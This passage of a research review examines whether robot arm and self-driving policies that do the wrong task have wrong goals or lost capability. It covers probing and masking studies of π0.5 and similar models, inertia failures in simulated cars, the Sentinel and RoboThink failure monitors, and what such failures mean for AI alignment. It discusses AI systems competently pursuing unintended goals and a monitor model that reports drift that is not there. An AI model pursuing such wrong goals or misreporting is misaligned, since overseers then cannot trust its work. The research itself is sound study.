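It is reasonable to call the unrequested tasks wrong goals in the sense that the arm competently brings about a result nobody wanted. But the policy had no examples of holding still to copy, because the demonstrations always showed a task in progress and some training pipelines delete the moments when the robot is motionless. Each model's behaviour is also better described as a set of habits with different strengths than as a single goal. Each model favoured one or two tasks, and π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, but the outcome from a given starting position often changed with the random noise used to generate the movement.

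Robots running the two versions of GR00T-N1.7 also started moving every time they were given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". The two versions completed some ordinary kitchen task in 61% and 73% of these runs.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the models from moving without a task, and it cut SmolVLA's success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. A second method compares the model's first planned movement with the one it would make given no instruction, and holds the arm still if they nearly match. This worked for five models but not for π0.5, where it blocked 22% of real instructions, mostly from three tasks, including putting the bowl on the plate. When π0.5 is asked to do the task it does by default, it moves much as it would with no instruction,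 so the comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

The third remedy was to fine-tune GR00T-N1.7 on data in which 15% of the instructions were empty, vague or random, and the correct response to those was to hold still. In 1,800 runs where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", the fine-tuned models never completed a task, though their arms often drifted by more than 5 cm. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as the version without this training.

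## Evidence from inside robot models

When the soup and the salad dressing are swapped and the arm delivers the soup instead of the dressing, a video can't show whether the arm is unable to find the dressing or finds it but doesn't act on it. Four studies from 2026 investigated this by examining what information about the task is present inside the networks and how blocking or changing that information affects the arm's movement.

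### Reading a signal and interfering with it

A VLA model splits its input into tokens, such as patches of the camera images and fragments of the instruction, and uses further tokens to represent the movement it is about to produce. Each layer of the network holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A mechanism called attention lets one token draw on the activations of others. The word "butter" can influence the gripper only if the movement tokens draw on its activations, either directly or through other tokens.

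A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the activations of a finished model. Given the activations $h$ of some layer, it picks the label

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h + b_k).$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible labels, such as the objects an instruction might name, and the researchers fit $w_k$ and $b_k$ on labeled examples. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer, but not that the model itself computes such a sum.

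To find out whether behaviour depends on a signal, researchers have to interfere with the signal. They can mask a connection, so that one group of tokens no longer receives information from another, or replace activations with ones from a different run, as Chen and colleagues did with π0.5's cache. Damage almost anywhere in a network may change its behaviour, so these experiments also need a comparison, such as a random change of the same size.

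### Instructions that register without deciding the action

The largest of the studies, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), covers five VLA models and more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. Grant, Zhao and Wang varied the prompt while keeping the scene the same. Besides the correct instruction, they used an empty prompt, a negated one ("don't pick up" the object), one about manner ("move slowly"), one that named another object, and one that changed partway through. A probe on π0.5's activations identified the type of prompt with 99.3% accuracy. Yet when the prompt was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction.

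The two figures are less puzzling than they seem, because the probe's task was easy. The prompts contain different words, so a classifier can separate "do not" from "move slowly" even if nothing in the network represents what negation requires. The demonstrations also didn't train π0.5 to connect "do not" with holding still. The failure could easily be a missing capability, even though the network encodes the difference in wording.

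Jiang and colleagues probed for the object named in the instruction, which is more relevant. In their trials, the arms mostly went for the scene's original object after the instruction had changed to another. The probes still identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. This rules out the explanation that fine-tuning had erased the object's identity. But high accuracy was to be expected, because the probes read the activations of the instruction's own tokens, where the name is part of the input.

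Replacing the object names in π0.5's instructions with random nouns, such as "volcano" and "umbrella", hardly affected its success at the original tasks in LIBERO's Object suite (98.2% to 96.6%). Giving it a random sentence instead of the instruction reduced success to 64.9% in that suite and 11.7% in the Goal suite. To see where in the network such changes have an effect, Jiang and colleagues applied the model's final readout to earlier layers, which gives a rough version of the movement at each stage. Naming another visible object altered these intermediate movements more than naming something absent did, and a random sentence altered them most. So the instruction does affect how the model computes the movement, but this measure shows only the size of the change, not whether it is towards the requested object.

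Fine-tuning also reorganised the instruction's activations. Jiang and colleagues split these activations into 12 shared components and found that, after fine-tuning, every component varied more with the scene and less with the named object in every layer they analysed from the second onwards. They say that none of this establishes why the arm goes to the wrong object.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

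Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, established part of the cause, at least for π0.5. In five tasks from the Object suite, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded what the gripper first closed on. Five of the six models they tested went to the requested object's usual place in 796 of 800 runs and never closed on the requested object. π0.5 also went to the usual place in most runs, but closed on the requested object in 42 of 200.

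When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, three of the models still went to the place that suited the scene's original task. The other three, all from Physical Intelligence, responded to the instruction, but mostly by moving the arm to where the requested object had stood in its own demonstrations, even though something else was there now. π0.5 did this in 157 of 200 runs.

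This makes Jiang and colleagues' trials harder to interpret. The Object suite has only two such usual places. If the original object and the newly requested one share a place, the arm will close on the original object whether it follows the scene or looks up a place from the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to each part of the camera image. In π0.5, averaged over nine objects, attention to the object in its new position was about 6.4 times the average for the image. In the other four models they measured, this ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. So π0.5 apparently locates the object but still reaches for its old position in most runs.

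Masking two routes separately tested whether this locating has any effect. In the "grounding" route, the image tokens draw on the instruction, and the movement tokens then draw on the image. In the "direct" route, the movement tokens draw on the instruction itself. The table shows the results of 200 runs with the objects swapped.

| π0.5 | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
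|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding route masked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route masked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both masked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column excludes two tasks in which the moved object happened to be at the suite's other usual location, where the arm might have grasped it out of habit, so the number of completions can exceed the figure in that column.

Masking the grounding route eliminated the correct reaches, so π0.5 was already using information from that route. Masking the direct route more than doubled the correct reaches and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81. In these tests, the two routes steer the arm in different directions, and the direct route usually determines where it goes. In the ordinary scenes the routes agree, and π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route masked. Training on those scenes therefore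 provides almost no signal for weakening the direct route.

The separation isn't perfect, because the instruction tokens in the direct route already contain information from the image, and the image tokens may carry some of the bias towards the old place. But the opposite effects of the two masks would be hard to explain if the network simply couldn't locate the object.

Zhang and colleagues turned the masks into a correction. Let $v$ be the direction in which the model refines its planned movement at each step, $v_g$ the part of it that disappears when the main camera's tokens cannot draw on the object names, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the direct route is masked. They replace $v$ with

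$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d,$$

which strengthens the first effect and removes the second, without any retraining. Over all ten Object tasks with swapped objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on LIBERO's ordinary tasks slipped from 96.7% to 95.2%. The weight of 5 came from trials on tasks that overlap with these. On runs that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those trials, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

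The guidance method in *When Vision Overrides Language* amplifies the whole instruction at once, so it strengthens both routes. When the alphabet soup was moved, the method cut correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other attempts went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

The correction's effect depends heavily on the object. It raised correct reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but brought no gain for the barbecue sauce, which π0.5's attention doesn't favour when the instruction names it. Jiang and colleagues' example of attention staying on the wrong object also involves barbecue sauce, so the two studies may not conflict.

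### Where a camera angle takes over

A misleading cue can also be a property of the whole image, such as the camera viewpoint. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on two simulated bowl tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then tested each instruction from the other task's viewpoint. They counted a trial as an attempt at the wrong task if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs, before and after a remedy called task scrubbing.

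| Model | Success, viewpoints exchanged | Attempts at the wrong task | Success, usual viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Before the remedy, all three models did badly when the viewpoints were exchanged, but π0 and π0.5 went for the wrong bowl almost every time and SmolVLA never did. Although the models were trained on the same demonstrations, SmolVLA's failures look like lost capability, while those of π0 and π0.5 look like a wrong target. Gerigk and colleagues counted attempts at the wrong task, not completions, so it is unclear how competent those attempts were.

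To locate the cue's influence, they needed a measure of which task the network's activations favour. Let $h$ be the average activations of the movement tokens in the last layer, $c_{\rm task}$ their usual value for the instructed task, and $c_{\rm cue}$ their usual value for the task that goes with the viewpoint. The "action margin" is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\rm task}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\rm cue}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\rm task} - c_{\rm cue}\rVert}.$$

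If $h$ is 3 units from the task's value and 1 unit from the cue's value, and the two values are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the activations are closer to the value for the viewpoint, which is the cue, than to the value for the task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, those with higher margins tended to have more attempts at the wrong task (a rank correlation of 0.83).

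They then masked one source of information at a time, layer by layer, and recorded how the margin changed. In each of the three models they plotted, images shifted the activations towards the viewpoint's task in the early layers. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction shifted them back towards the right task, but in the models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

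During training, task scrubbing adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image activations. The part of the network that produces those activations receives the opposite training signal, so it learns to make the classifier fail. This makes the instruction a more reliable guide to the task than the images. Scrubbing removed the wrong attempts in π0, though π0 still failed in 52% of runs with swapped viewpoints, compared with 31% with the usual ones. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the model still went for the wrong bowl about 90% of the time.

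On a real two-armed robot, the cues were the colour of a cup and a towel in the background. Scrubbing raised a SmolVLA variant's success with mismatched cues from 0% to 100% of 40 trials.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried penalising attention to the images. By their measure, language then supplied over 90% of the influence on the movement's activations, yet π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of runs. The size of an input's contribution is thus a poor guide to what it controls, which is a reason not to read too much into Jiang and colleagues' finding that instruction tokens supply only 26 to 28% of the attention-weighted input to π0.5's movements in LIBERO.

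### Whether unused information is a capability

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an arm that fetches the soup instead of the salad dressing has a wrong goal only if it is capable of fetching the dressing. Evidence from inside the network seems to help determine whether it is. If the network already contains what it needs to fetch the dressing, and a small change brings that into use, then the arm had the capability but failed to select it.

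One reply is that information is not a capability until something uses it to act. The camera image also contains the position of every object on the table, and a good enough classifier could extract it, but the camera still can't fetch those objects. Similarly, a probe can extract information from the policy's internal state that the policy itself may have no means of extracting.

Gerigk and colleagues' results support this reply. After scrubbing, fresh probes could still identify the task from the image activations, although π0 no longer attempted the wrong task. If readable information were enough to show that a model has a shortcut, the scrubbed model would still have one. The results also show that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. During training, the accuracy of a probe that ran alongside the model fell to chance or below, apparently because the activations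 kept shifting. Once they stopped shifting, the information was readable again.

I think the reply holds against the evidence from probes but not against the masking results. In π0.5, one route to the movement already uses the moved object's position, since masking that route reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0. Blocking a competing route let the same weights complete more than five times as many tasks. If the network can complete 81 of 200 tasks and random movement completes none, then by Everitt and colleagues' ratio π0.5 normally uses less than a fifth of its capability.

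The same argument leads to a different conclusion for π0, the older model. Its attention doesn't follow the moved object. By Zhang and colleagues' stricter count, it made no correct reaches in 200 runs with either mask, and a repeat with 250 runs per mask produced only two, both with the grounding route masked. This evidence suggests that π0 lacks the ability to find the object, though a video of it returning to the usual place would look much like a video of π0.5 doing the same. Even within π0.5, the results differ between the milk and the barbecue sauce, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular failure reflects a wrong goal than whether a model has one.

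Scrubbing is weaker evidence on this point than the masks because Gerigk and colleagues applied it from the start of training. The scrubbed π0 therefore shows what that design can learn, not what the original π0 could already do.

### Telling an inner goal from a stored habit

A robot arm that moves capably to the wrong place may be following a habit rather than pursuing a wrong goal. On the structural view of goals, a network has a goal only if it contains a signal that represents an outcome and guides whatever movements bring that outcome about, whereas a habit needs only a signal that picks out a place or a path.

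π0.5's direct route looks like the second kind. In one test, Zhang and colleagues moved the orange juice and let the movement tokens draw on the instruction for another object, while the image tokens still drew on the instruction for the juice. The gripper went to that other object's usual place in 16 of 50 runs. It never went there when the movement tokens drew on the juice's own instruction or on none. Read this way, the instruction works like an address. Together with the grounding route, this fits Soares's picture of a mixture of tendencies better than it fits a single wrong goal.

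Grant and colleagues recorded activations from the part of π0.5 that generates movement while it did one task, then used them to replace its activations in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the movements matched the recorded task more closely than the requested one. Random changes of the same size produced this match no more often than chance. In tests on a real arm, they also moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it grasped the wrong block if one was there and closed on empty space if not.

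One paper concludes that the model runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. But at every step, its experiment replaced the activations in the last two of the model's 18 layers with activations computed while the object was in its old position. The movement is almost determined by that depth, so even a policy with a good goal would repeat its old movement. Without the replacement, the same arm went to the object in its new position.

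Another of their experiments comes closer to finding a goal. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5 completed a chosen task in 12 of 150 runs. They then computed a single direction from runs with the real instruction and added it to the instruction's activations in an early layer, which raised the number of completed runs to 113. Adding a random direction instead gave 6, and adding another task's direction gave 2. The network therefore has a compact internal signal that selects what the arm does.

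The test doesn't settle whether the signal selects an outcome or a habit, because it used the ordinary scene, where both lead to the same movement. The obvious next step is to add the same direction after moving the objects to places no demonstration used, or after putting a box in the way. If the arm still put the right object in the right place, it would have something much like an inner goal. If it went to the old spot, the signal would only be selecting a stored movement.

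Planning in Ngo and colleagues' sense would require more, and none of the four studies tested for it. LingBot-VA, one of the models in Jiang and colleagues' trials, would be a good model to test because it learns to predict future camera frames along with its actions. Experimenters could alter the predicted frames to show the soup in the basket instead of the dressing, and see whether the arm moves differently.

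## Failures seen while robots and cars are running

Someone investigating a failed drive usually has only a record of what the car did, and several explanations may fit that record. Nearly all the driving evidence here comes from simulators, but the policies drove whole routes and nobody had deliberately added a cue to mislead them.

### What the driving-history result measured

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) reports the result that de Haan and colleagues cite as strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang's team trained policies on 2.5 million frames of driving by the built-in navigation system of *Grand Theft Auto V*, then tested them at eight locations not seen in training. The policy that received the car's past positions drove about half as far as the one that didn't (144.92 against 268.95).

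That distance is the average a car drove between interventions. If a car got stuck or stopped moving for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over for a while, and that driving didn't count. A car that hit something and carried on needed no intervention, so the measure mostly reflects how long a car kept going. The distances themselves are uncertain, because the same policies needed 2.94 and 1.30 interventions per 100 metres, which would mean only 34 and 77 metres between interventions. Presumably the two measures average the runs differently. The policy without the history still drove farther between interventions when the overhead view had north at the top instead of the car's direction of travel (96.70 with the history, 235.85 without).

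Wang and colleagues blamed behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. Adding a road map also shortened the distance, though by much less, so the history may not be the only harmful input. Their main comparison separated interventions after collisions from those after long stops, but none of the policies in it received the history. The published figures therefore don't show how often the history made the car freeze and how often it made the car crash.

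### The car that does not set off again

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) identified one reason a car might freeze. Their policy drives in the open-source simulator CARLA, using a camera image, the car's current speed and a direction such as "take the next right". In the recordings it learned from, a car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a moment later, so zero speed is correlated with no acceleration. A policy that learns this correlation stops too often and has trouble starting again. They call this the inertia problem.

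Suppose a driver waits at a light for 20 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. The rule "if stationary, stay stationary" is right on 199 of the 200 frames, all but the one in which the driver sets off. A car that follows this rule never leaves the light. It can follow the rule using only its current speed reading, without the memory of earlier frames that the copycat policies used to work out their last action.

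Codevilla and colleagues counted an inertia failure when the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours, and in most conditions the policies trained on 10 hours drove best. They attribute this to common behaviour accumulating in the recordings faster than variety does.

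They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to pick up visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. The random seed also affected how policies failed. Of two policies trained on the same data with the same settings, one ended more runs by hitting other vehicles, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop when there was no hazard.

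### Reading the stopped car both ways

A car that stays stopped at a green light may still be able to drive, even though its failure to move looks like lost capability. It drove to the light, kept to its lane and stopped in the right place. If it can do so again once someone gets it moving, it still has the skill of driving, and one input is preventing it from using that skill.

The failure is a wrong goal only if the car is achieving something by standing still. Its goal might be to remain stationary, or it might put avoiding collisions ahead of everything else. The second goal would have fitted the training data well, because good driving in the demonstrations also avoided collisions.

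An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing the speed reading. While the car is stopped at a green light with a clear road ahead, the experimenter gives the policy a false reading of 5 metres per second. If the policy presses the throttle, the zero reading was what kept the car stopped. If it brakes, it may be trying to remain stationary. If nothing changes, the cause is probably something else in the scene.

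Two further tests would check whether the car is pursuing a goal. In the first, the experimenter would set the car rolling on an empty road. If its goal is to remain stationary, it should brake to a standstill each time. In the second, which tests for excessive caution, the experimenter would leave the car's speed at zero and remove all other traffic. If the car had been waiting to avoid a collision, it should then set off.

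I expect most inertia failures come from a rule linking zero speed to no throttle. If so, the car has kept its skill and isn't pursuing a wrong goal, so neither category describes the failure well.

### Driving systems of 2025 and 2026

Standing still for too long remains a common failure of simulated cars. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight driving systems on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. The table shows five of them; the other three stood still 7% to 25% of the time.

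| System | Time stationary | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 17.9% |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 71.2% |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 85.9% |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 91.2% |

PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules and has direct access to the simulator's state, so its 20% is a rough guide to how much waiting these routes require. VAD and UniAD, two older but widely used systems, stand still more than twice as much. TFv6, a policy that Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues introduced in *LEAD* (2025), stands still no more than PDM-Lite. These figures don't establish why the cars stopped, but Tang, Zhou and colleagues warn in *CausalVAD* (2026) that driving models trained by imitation can still learn to rely on their own past speed and acceleration.

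The benchmark's comfort score had hidden the problem because it scored each second separately, and a stationary car passes every test of smooth motion. VAD and UniAD therefore came out as the two most comfortable systems. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that the benchmark's standard controller often replaced a policy's steering with its own. When they stopped this on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, which means the controller had supplied much of the skill that UniAD appeared to have kept. VAD's score hardly changed.

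Some designers avoid the inertia problem by not giving the policy the car's speed. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, left it out because in early trials the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit. But their policy relied on another cue, the direction the car was facing. The expert pulled out to overtake only when the road was clear, so in the recordings a car already turned outwards had a clear road. When the researchers rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees in scenes with oncoming traffic, the policy's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. Like the brake light, the angle results from the expert's decision, but the policy treats it as a reason for that decision. This failure looks more like a wrong goal than the stopped car does, because the policy plans to complete a recognisable manoeuvre, though a simple link between angle and speed would also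 explain it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a clearer contrast in TFv6's predecessor, TFv5, which steers by a single target point on its route. If the point is far away or behind the car, the planned path breaks down entirely. If the point is in the next lane, the car steers aggressively towards it and ignores the traffic, which they call "goal-fixated" behaviour. The car also steers back towards the point after drifting off its route. Changing its movements to reach the same place is some evidence that it has a goal, though a simple control loop could do the same.

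The two faults responded to different changes. Removing a small network that gave the target point too much influence raised the driving score on longer routes from 34.1 to 40.7, mainly by preventing the breakdowns. To reduce the fixation, Nguyen and colleagues gave the policy three route points instead of one, which raised the score to 42.1.

Other stops have nothing to do with copying. In *SafePlanner* (2026), a car running Baidu's Apollo software stays at a stop sign because of an error in a coded condition. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning that stops halfway through tight turns even though it has room to finish, perhaps because it never met such turns in training. Imitation-learned policies may also fail at junctions for reasons other than trouble starting from rest. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End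 AI Autopilots* (2025) found that LMDrive usually failed to clear a junction in time when it started from rest with other traffic present, but drove straight across from rest when it was alone at a constant red light.

### Sentinel: erratic plans and steady failures

People who operate robots need to detect a failure before they can explain it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks separately for erratic behaviour and for steady behaviour that isn't completing the task. It needs a description of the task and some recordings of successful runs, but no examples of failure.

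To detect erratic behaviour, Sentinel compares successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. A policy that could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side may produce different plans by chance, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences:

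$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of movements the robot makes before replanning, and $t = jk$ is the current step. The old and new distributions over the shared moments are $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$, and $\hat{D}$ measures how much they differ. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from the successful runs. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, the designers set the threshold at the level that 95% of the recorded runs stayed below. Agia and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate then stays within the chosen limit for new successful runs of the same kind.

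A robot may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place even when its plans are consistent. To catch these failures, a vision-language model receives the video so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable because these failures are usually less urgent than a flailing arm. Together, this detector and the one that checks plan consistency caught over 97% of the failures of diffusion policies in simulation and on real robots, 18% more than either caught alone.

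Erratic plans often indicate a capability failure, and the video check would have to catch an arm that skilfully delivers the wrong object. But Sentinel defines steady failure as whatever is not erratic, so the category also includes the car at the green light and an arm that always reaches two centimetres too high. A policy can produce the same plan every time and fail without pursuing any goal. Erratic behaviour doesn't rule out a goal either, since an arm might keep switching between two good ways of reaching the right object.

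An alarm alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines Sentinel with a method that traces a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that most influenced them. Such a method might show whether recordings of waiting at red lights caused a car to stop.

### RoboThink: correcting the task or the movement

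*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that both detects and corrects failures. A fast policy moves the robot, while a slower vision-language model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, checks on it every few stretches of movement. The model can send one kind of correction for what the system's designers call a wrong goal and another for wrong execution.

When the robot has the wrong goal, the model rewrites the instruction to name what the user wants, such as milk instead of cream cheese. This alone rarely works once the robot has started, because no demonstration of the new task began from its current position. RoboThink therefore makes the robot retrace its movements with the gripper open before it follows the new instruction. This requires no extra training.

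For wrong execution, the vision-language model compares the commanded movements with the actual ones and sends advice such as "push right, slightly". Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed offset to every movement command, so that the arm kept drifting to one side. Simply adding the advice to the policy's ordinary instruction made it perform worse, so they trained the policy to use the advice, on movements that the vision-language model had corrected. They also paired the same scene with different advice and different target movements, so that the policy could not determine the right movement from the scene alone. In a smaller version of the training, this pairing raised success under a constant offset from 47% to 82%. Chen and colleagues' added demonstrations discourage lookup in a similar way.

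The table gives success rates on simulated LIBERO tasks.

| Problem | Without the model's help | With RoboThink |
|---|---|---|
| Robot told the wrong task | 0% | 96% |
| User changes the task partway through | 7% | 91% |
| Request worded unusually | 51% | 73% |
| Same offset in every run | 9% | 87% |
| Random offset, fixed within each run | 42% | 84% |
| No fault | 96% | 89% |

The last row shows a cost, as the model sometimes reported a drift that wasn't there.

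RoboThink's "wrong goal" is mostly different from goal misgeneralization. A robot that fetches cream cheese after being told to fetch cream cheese has generalized correctly from a bad instruction. Failures caused by unusual wording are closer to goal misgeneralization, because the policy receives a genuine request and fails to carry it out. Shah and colleagues count rewording a prompt as tuning, so the rise in success rate from 51% to 73% suggests that the policy was capable of the task in many of the failed runs. We can't tell from the success rates whether it was competently doing something else in those runs.

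"Wrong execution" doesn't always mean lost capability either. Subtracting the model's estimate of the offset from an untrained policy's movements restored success to 84% under the constant offset and 93% under the random one. The policy had kept its skill, and the fault lay between its commands and the arm. Conversely, the 7% success rate after a change of task shows that a policy can receive the right instruction and still be unable to carry it out from its current position.

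Neither correction would obviously help the arm that is asked for the salad dressing but delivers the soup after the two have changed places. The instruction already uses familiar words, and the arm already reaches the spot it aims for. RoboThink could have the arm put the soup back and start again, but the arm would probably return to the same spot.

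## What robot failures can and cannot show about AI alignment

A robot arm that delivers soup instead of salad dressing does little harm. Alignment researchers are interested in such failures because a more capable system might fail in a similar way with much worse results. Whether the comparison holds depends on what caused the arm's mistake and whether a more capable system would share that cause.

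### From a misread cause to a wrong goal

The Amsterdam thesis, which defined goal misgeneralization by success rates, makes the most direct argument. If the true cause of the right action occurs in training together with a feature that is easier to learn, the policy may rely on that feature instead. When the two no longer occur together, the policy follows the easier feature and pursues a different task from the intended one. The thesis concludes that goal misgeneralization is a direct consequence of causal confusion, and that removing the confusion would correct the goal.

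There is good evidence for the early steps. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. They told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection, but all three consistently tried to pick up the coke, a task found only in another part. They also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot, always pairing one instruction with one camera viewpoint and a second instruction with another. When they gave the policy the second instruction with the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

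The last step is weaker, because relying on the wrong feature produces a wrong goal only if the policy can still do something competently. The simulated two-legged robot that copied its own previous actions fell over. Some alignment researchers distinguish between two kinds of causal confusion. They expect a system that is confused about causes in general to make incompetent predictions in new conditions, but one that is confused about the things its goals concern might competently bring about changes that don't serve the purpose of its training.

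The thesis proposes reducing the confusion by specifying tasks better. A reward is a single number, so several different tasks can earn the same reward, whereas a sentence can describe what someone wants in much more detail. VLA models are a fair test of this idea because they receive their tasks as sentences, yet they still substitute familiar tasks for requested ones. A more expressive instruction doesn't help much if the demonstrations allow the policy to ignore it or to use it only as a label.

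### Whether scale removes the confusion

If causal confusion disappeared as models and datasets grew, robot failures would reveal little about advanced AI. One argument that it won't disappear uses an example about ice cream. Suppose that people wearing shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, and that the data doesn't record the weather. If $s$ is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, the best prediction is

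$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9\,s + 0.25\,(1-s).$$

This gives 77% in a place where $s$ is 0.8 and 38% where $s$ is 0.2. Collecting ten times as much data in the sunny place only makes the 77% more precise, and pooling data from both places gives an average that is wrong for each. The second half of the argument is that developers train large models to predict fixed data and then use them to act. A system meant to sell ice cream might persuade people to put on shorts, which would not affect sales.

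Critics have replied that a large network might infer the weather from other clues, such as purchases of sunscreen. It might also learn from text that clothing doesn't cause a desire for ice cream, much as people learn from books that smoking causes cancer. Critics also argue that shortcuts compress data poorly, so a model should eventually discard them as it has to account for more data. A network may also have learned the right features already, in which case a little retraining could bring them into use.

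Defenders of the argument answer that a network without labels or experiments can't check a variable it has inferred, and that retraining may just teach it the accidental correlations of the new setting. They also doubt that causal knowledge learned from text would be robust.

Some direct evidence now favours the optimists. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies to play video games by behavioural cloning and released more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play. In a simple test problem, they found that more data and a deeper network made policies rely more on true causes, at least for some kinds of causal reasoning. They saw a similar pattern in game-playing models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

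This seems to conflict with the results of Codevilla and colleagues, whose driving policies got stuck more often as the training data grew, and of Chen and colleagues, whose robot arms gained almost nothing from additional demonstrations. I think the results differ mostly because of what the added data contained. More driving data in the invented brake-light example would include more frames in which the light and the pedestrian call for different actions, and a large enough network could learn from them. But if every demonstration pairs an instruction with the same movement, even a million demonstrations contain no such mismatch.

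Xing and colleagues give a formula for one version of this problem. Suppose a dataset has two equal parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that within each part, task and viewpoint are independent. Let $C$ be the total variety within the parts, which is the sum of four entropies, one for tasks and one for viewpoints in each part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between task and viewpoint is then

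$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

If each part has one task and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the correlation falls to 1/3.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the viewpoint still shows exactly which part of the dataset a scene came from, and a policy can use it to rule out half of the tasks. With variety within each part, the policy needs the instruction to choose among the remaining four tasks, but it never has to do a task from an unusual viewpoint. Xing and colleagues also prove that an upper limit on the correlation falls towards zero as the parts share more tasks and viewpoints, so overlap between the parts matters as well as variety within them.

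Results from Tagor and colleagues suggest that even mild confusion can matter on longer tasks. When they reduced the wind's disturbance of their simulated ant's compass to 15% strength, ordinary imitation methods did about as well in the medium maze as versions that ignored the compass. One succeeded in 80.2% of runs, compared with 86.5% for its compass-free version, and another did slightly better than its compass-free version. In the large maze, though, the best ordinary method succeeded in only 21.2% of runs, compared with 51.8% for a method that ignored the compass. The researchers attribute the gap to small errors accumulating over the longer route. A confusion that matters on long tasks could therefore look harmless in a test on short ones.

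### A misread feature that becomes an objective

Confusion has a different effect when it enters a reward instead of a policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a network to score robot behaviour by showing it pairs of runs and which run in each pair was better. The standard model they used turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

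$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

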